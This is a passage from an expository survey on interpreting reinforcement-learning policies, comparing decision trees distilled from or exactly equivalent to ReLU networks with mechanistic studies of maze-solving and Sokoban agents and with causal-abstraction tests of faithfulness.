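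These simplified models were derived from the network's internal states, so they used more information about the network than a tree fitted to its actions does. Both kinds of error matter to an auditor. A student that performs better than its network in new situations makes the network look safer than it is.

### Rewriting a network exactly as a tree

Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, shows that any network with piecewise linear activation functions, such as ReLU, has an equivalent decision tree that gives the same output on every possible input. Aytekin concludes that neural networks are interpretable by design and that the idea of a black box is obsolete. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) formally proves the equivalence for feedforward ReLU networks, but notes that finding and storing all the linear regions is a challenge.

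As in Orfanos's translation of a small network, each test asks whether a ReLU is on, and each leaf contains a linear formula. Consider a cart-pole network with one layer of 30 ReLUs, which has 212 adjustable numbers. Thirty yes-or-no answers allow about a billion combinations. Most of them contradict each other, and with four inputs the number that can occur is at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{4}\binom{30}{i} = 31{,}931$$

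The tree could therefore have about 150 times as many leaves as the network has parameters. *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that removes the contradictory branches while building the tree.

Policies use only some of their possible branches in practice. In *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks*, Orfanos and Lelis (2023) trained policies with 32 ReLUs, which allow about 4.3 billion on/off combinations. Only about 200 to 5,000 occurred in 100 episodes. That is still a lot to read, and they acknowledge that they assumed, but did not test, that their trees were interpretable.

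Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, build only the branches that the training data reach. They estimate that converting a network with 10,000 hidden units this way would take 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory, whereas an earlier exact method would need an impossible amount. If an input produces a new combination of active hidden units, the tree has no branch for it until someone adds one, and an auditor may care most about such unfamiliar inputs.

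Even a small exact tree would leave out the network's intermediate results. A unit in the third layer works with values calculated by the second, but the corresponding test in the tree uses only the original inputs. Chang and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has a single hidden unit. To describe the network to a solver, they need a variable *z* for that unit's output, but their description of the equivalent tree contains only the inputs and the action.

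They give the lack of internal variables as a reason why trees are easier to verify. In their experiments, verification was up to 21 times as fast with the tree on MountainCar and twice as fast on cart-pole. Removing the internal variables helps with a proof about behaviour, but someone asking about the mechanism wants to know about those variables.

Writing out the tree also hides repetition. Lee and Jaakkola (2019) point out in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* that *M* units can represent a tree with 2^M leaves because the branches share parameters. The predicting controller above uses one instruction three times to move the ball. A tree would spread the effects of that instruction over many leaves, with no sign that they have a common source.

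Monke and colleagues say that their trees have the same "inner" logic as the networks, but they concede that this interpretability "remains theoretical" until someone simplifies the trees. They simplify them by multiplying each input by its coefficient in the leaf's formula, which gives the input's exact contribution to the output. This shows which inputs mattered in that case, but not the network's intermediate calculations.

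A very small network can be explained almost completely. Orfanos and Lelis trained a mountain-car policy with one hidden unit and simplified its tree to a rule that accelerates in whichever direction the car is moving. The rule scored 92.2, compared with 92.8 for the original. The networks in the studies below are far too large for this.

### A maze network with more than one goal

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a network with 3.5 million parameters that moves through mazes to find cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right five-by-five region. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes finds it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner instead.

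A purely behavioural model from the study gives some idea of what a distilled tree would show. The researchers used about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose at a fork between the cheese and the corner. A logistic regression on three distances predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese still mattered after they controlled for the number of steps, which suggests that the agent responds to cheese that appears close by.

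A tree fitted to the same mazes could probably have revealed this, but one fitted only to the training mazes could not, because going to the cheese and going to the top-right region required much the same moves in training.

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels of activations, each a 16-by-16 grid that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. In 11 of these channels, the activations followed the position of the cheese.

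To check whether the network used this information, they replaced the activations in those channels with ones recorded in a different maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, copying them from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing. Across 200 mazes, this swap changed the agent's preferred action at the fork in 11% of cases, compared with 40% when the cheese was in a different place. The channels therefore affect the agent mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

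The researchers could also redirect the agent by setting just one of that layer's 32,768 activations to 5.5. The agent then often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner. Real cheese in a given place attracted the agent more strongly than editing all 11 channels did, so the network probably has other ways of tracking the cheese that the researchers didn't find.

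Someone reading a tree could learn when this agent tends to go for the cheese, but not that the network stores the cheese's position several times or that changing one of the network's internal values can send the agent somewhere else.

### A plan inside a Sokoban player

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a recurrent network learned to plan in this game without being given a model of how the game responds to moves. The network runs three rounds of computation before each move. The paper defines planning as forming sequences of future actions, evaluating their predicted consequences and choosing actions accordingly.

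They began with *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's activations. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both did much better than similar probes that received only the board. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed routes from boxes to targets. The predicted routes became more accurate if the agent had to stand still for five steps first.

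A probe can read information that the network never uses, so the researchers also tried to change the plan. They designed levels with a short route and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. They then used the probes' weights to edit the network's activations, marking the short route as unused and pointing the agent or the box towards the long one. As a control, they made edits of similar size with the weights of untrained probes. The table shows the percentage of 200 levels that the agent solved by the long route.

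| Layer edited | Agent's route | Control | Box's route | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The edits usually worked, which is good evidence that the stored routes guide the agent's moves.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studied a network of the same design and found a plan inside it that predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead. It also found that the agent sometimes paces in cycles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute. A tree without memory can't copy this. The whole board is visible and each move has a fixed result, so if the tree returned the board to an earlier state, it would repeat the same cycle forever. A working tree would have to leave the pacing out, so its reader couldn't learn from it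 that the network needs the extra time.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how this network builds its plan. Particular channels stand for directions, so a high value at a square in a "down" channel means the agent will push a box down from there. The weights between channels extend a route square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a route and cancel it. When two routes compete for the same box, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other.

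To test this account, they erased the information that the channels carried over from earlier steps. Erasing it from the 59 channels they had identified as storing routes reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing it from the other 37 reduced the share by 10.5%. Erasing it from a random 37 of the route channels still reduced the share by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

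The account also explains a preference that a tree could only describe. The agent tends to choose short routes, and Taufeeque and colleagues found that a short route usually wins because its two ends meet sooner. The values in the route channels don't reflect length at all, although each step lowers the reward by 0.1 and a reader would naturally expect the network to compare lengths. The researchers used this finding to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

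The researchers also got the network, which had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, to solve a 40-by-40 level by multiplying the weights that extend routes by 1.4. Nothing in a tree distilled on the small boards would suggest this change. If the tree had one input per square, it would have no inputs for the larger level's 1,500 additional squares.

### A test for the student's inner steps

These experiments test a claim about a network's inner workings by changing them and observing what happens. *Causal abstraction* generalizes this test. An algorithm counts as a faithful simplification of a network if changing one of the algorithm's variables has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) proposes this as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, the field that looks for understandable algorithms inside networks.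 According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), any program can be treated as a causal model, so the test also applies to trees and programmatic policies.

The basic experiment, which *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024) traces to earlier work by Geiger and colleagues, is the *interchange intervention*. The first tree in the introduction to cart-pole can serve as an example:

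```
if angular_velocity > 0:
    push right if angle > -0.02, else left
else:
    push right if angle > 0.02, else left
```

The tree pushes left in a base state with an angle of 0.01 and an angular velocity of −0.4, and also in a source state with an angle of −0.05 and an angular velocity of 0.4. If we run the tree on the base state but replace its answer to the first test with the source state's answer, "yes", the tree pushes right, because the base state's angle of 0.01 is above −0.02.

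The engineer then looks for a group of activations in the network that might hold the answer to the same test. They run the network on the base state, overwrite those activations with their values from the source state, and check whether the network also pushes right. This is a demanding check, because neither state leads to a push to the right by itself. Over many pairs of base states *b* and source states *s*, the score is

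$$\Pr_{b,s}\big[\text{tree}_{H \leftarrow H(s)}(b) = \text{network}_{N \leftarrow N(s)}(b)\big]$$

where *H* is the answer to the test and *N* is the matching group of activations. To count as an account of the mechanism, the tree has to score well for all its inner tests. A low score may also mean that the engineer chose the wrong activations, so a failed search doesn't prove that the network has no such variable.

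A tree can match the network on every input and still fail this test. If a network passes its one input *x* through a single ReLU, the equivalent tree checks whether *x* is positive and outputs *x* if it is and 0 if it isn't. When the base input is −1 and the source input is 2, copying the "yes" from the source makes the tree output −1, but copying the ReLU's activation makes the network output 2. The outputs differ because the ReLU passes on a number, while the tree's check passes on only a yes or a no.

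Mini and colleagues' experiment with the cheese channels was a test of this kind for a single variable. In 11% of cases the action changed when it shouldn't have, so the match was only approximate. Researchers generally have to settle for approximate matches in large networks.

### Gaps in accounts of the mechanism

Looking inside a network doesn't guarantee a complete or correct account either. Taufeeque and colleagues could not find a clear meaning for 21 of the Sokoban network's 96 channels, and they describe their work as partial. Probes can also pick up misleading correlations, as trees can. The same study found that earlier probes had relied partly on channels that were only correlated with the plan. Edits based on the probe for the agent's movement changed the agent's action as intended in 20.7% of cases, compared with 53.2% for edits to the channels themselves.

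A network's behaviour may also have more than one good explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports experiments in which several different parts of one network each reproduced its behaviour, and a single part allowed several interpretations. Several algorithms also passed tests of causal alignment with the same network. These results weaken the claim that interventions reveal a unique mechanism. An explanation that passes such a test is still better supported than a distilled tree, because the test rules out many explanations that match only the behaviour.

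Researchers disagree about how far to trust the tests. Makelov and colleagues warned that some interchange methods can produce convincing but illusory explanations, according to Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Wu and colleagues argue that the definition behind this warning would also reject reasonable explanations, and that the illusions seen in practice come from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their methods.

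*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* discusses a pragmatic response to these problems, under which an explanation only has to let people predict or control the network. A tree can let people predict the network within the range of states where someone has checked that the two agree. Mini and colleagues controlled a network from inside by changing one activation, but a tree offers no direct way to do this.

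A student and an account of the network's mechanism can be hard to tell apart. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes work from the 1990s that grouped a recurrent network's hidden states and treated each group as one state of a simple machine. The result looks like the small state machines that some researchers use as policies, but its states correspond to something in the network because they come from the network's activations.

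### When a student is enough

An ordinary student is still a good source of hypotheses about the network. The *Pong* tree that tested the opponent's paddle led researchers to suspect that the network relied on it too, which they could check by changing the game. A tree could also guide work inside a network. If it tests the distance to the nearest box, an engineer can train a probe for that distance and then change the activations the probe reads. Without such a hypothesis, it is hard to know which of thousands of activations to examine first.

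If the student replaces the network, nobody needs an explanation of how the network worked. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people should use inherently interpretable models for such decisions, and that trying to explain black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could cause serious harm. A distilled tree that runs in place of its network fits this advice if it is small enough to read.

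Rudin's advice is harder to follow when the readable policy performs much worse, as Zhu and colleagues' cart-pole program did. An engineer can then keep the network and use the program as a shield, but reading the program won't explain why the network output the actions that the shield blocked.
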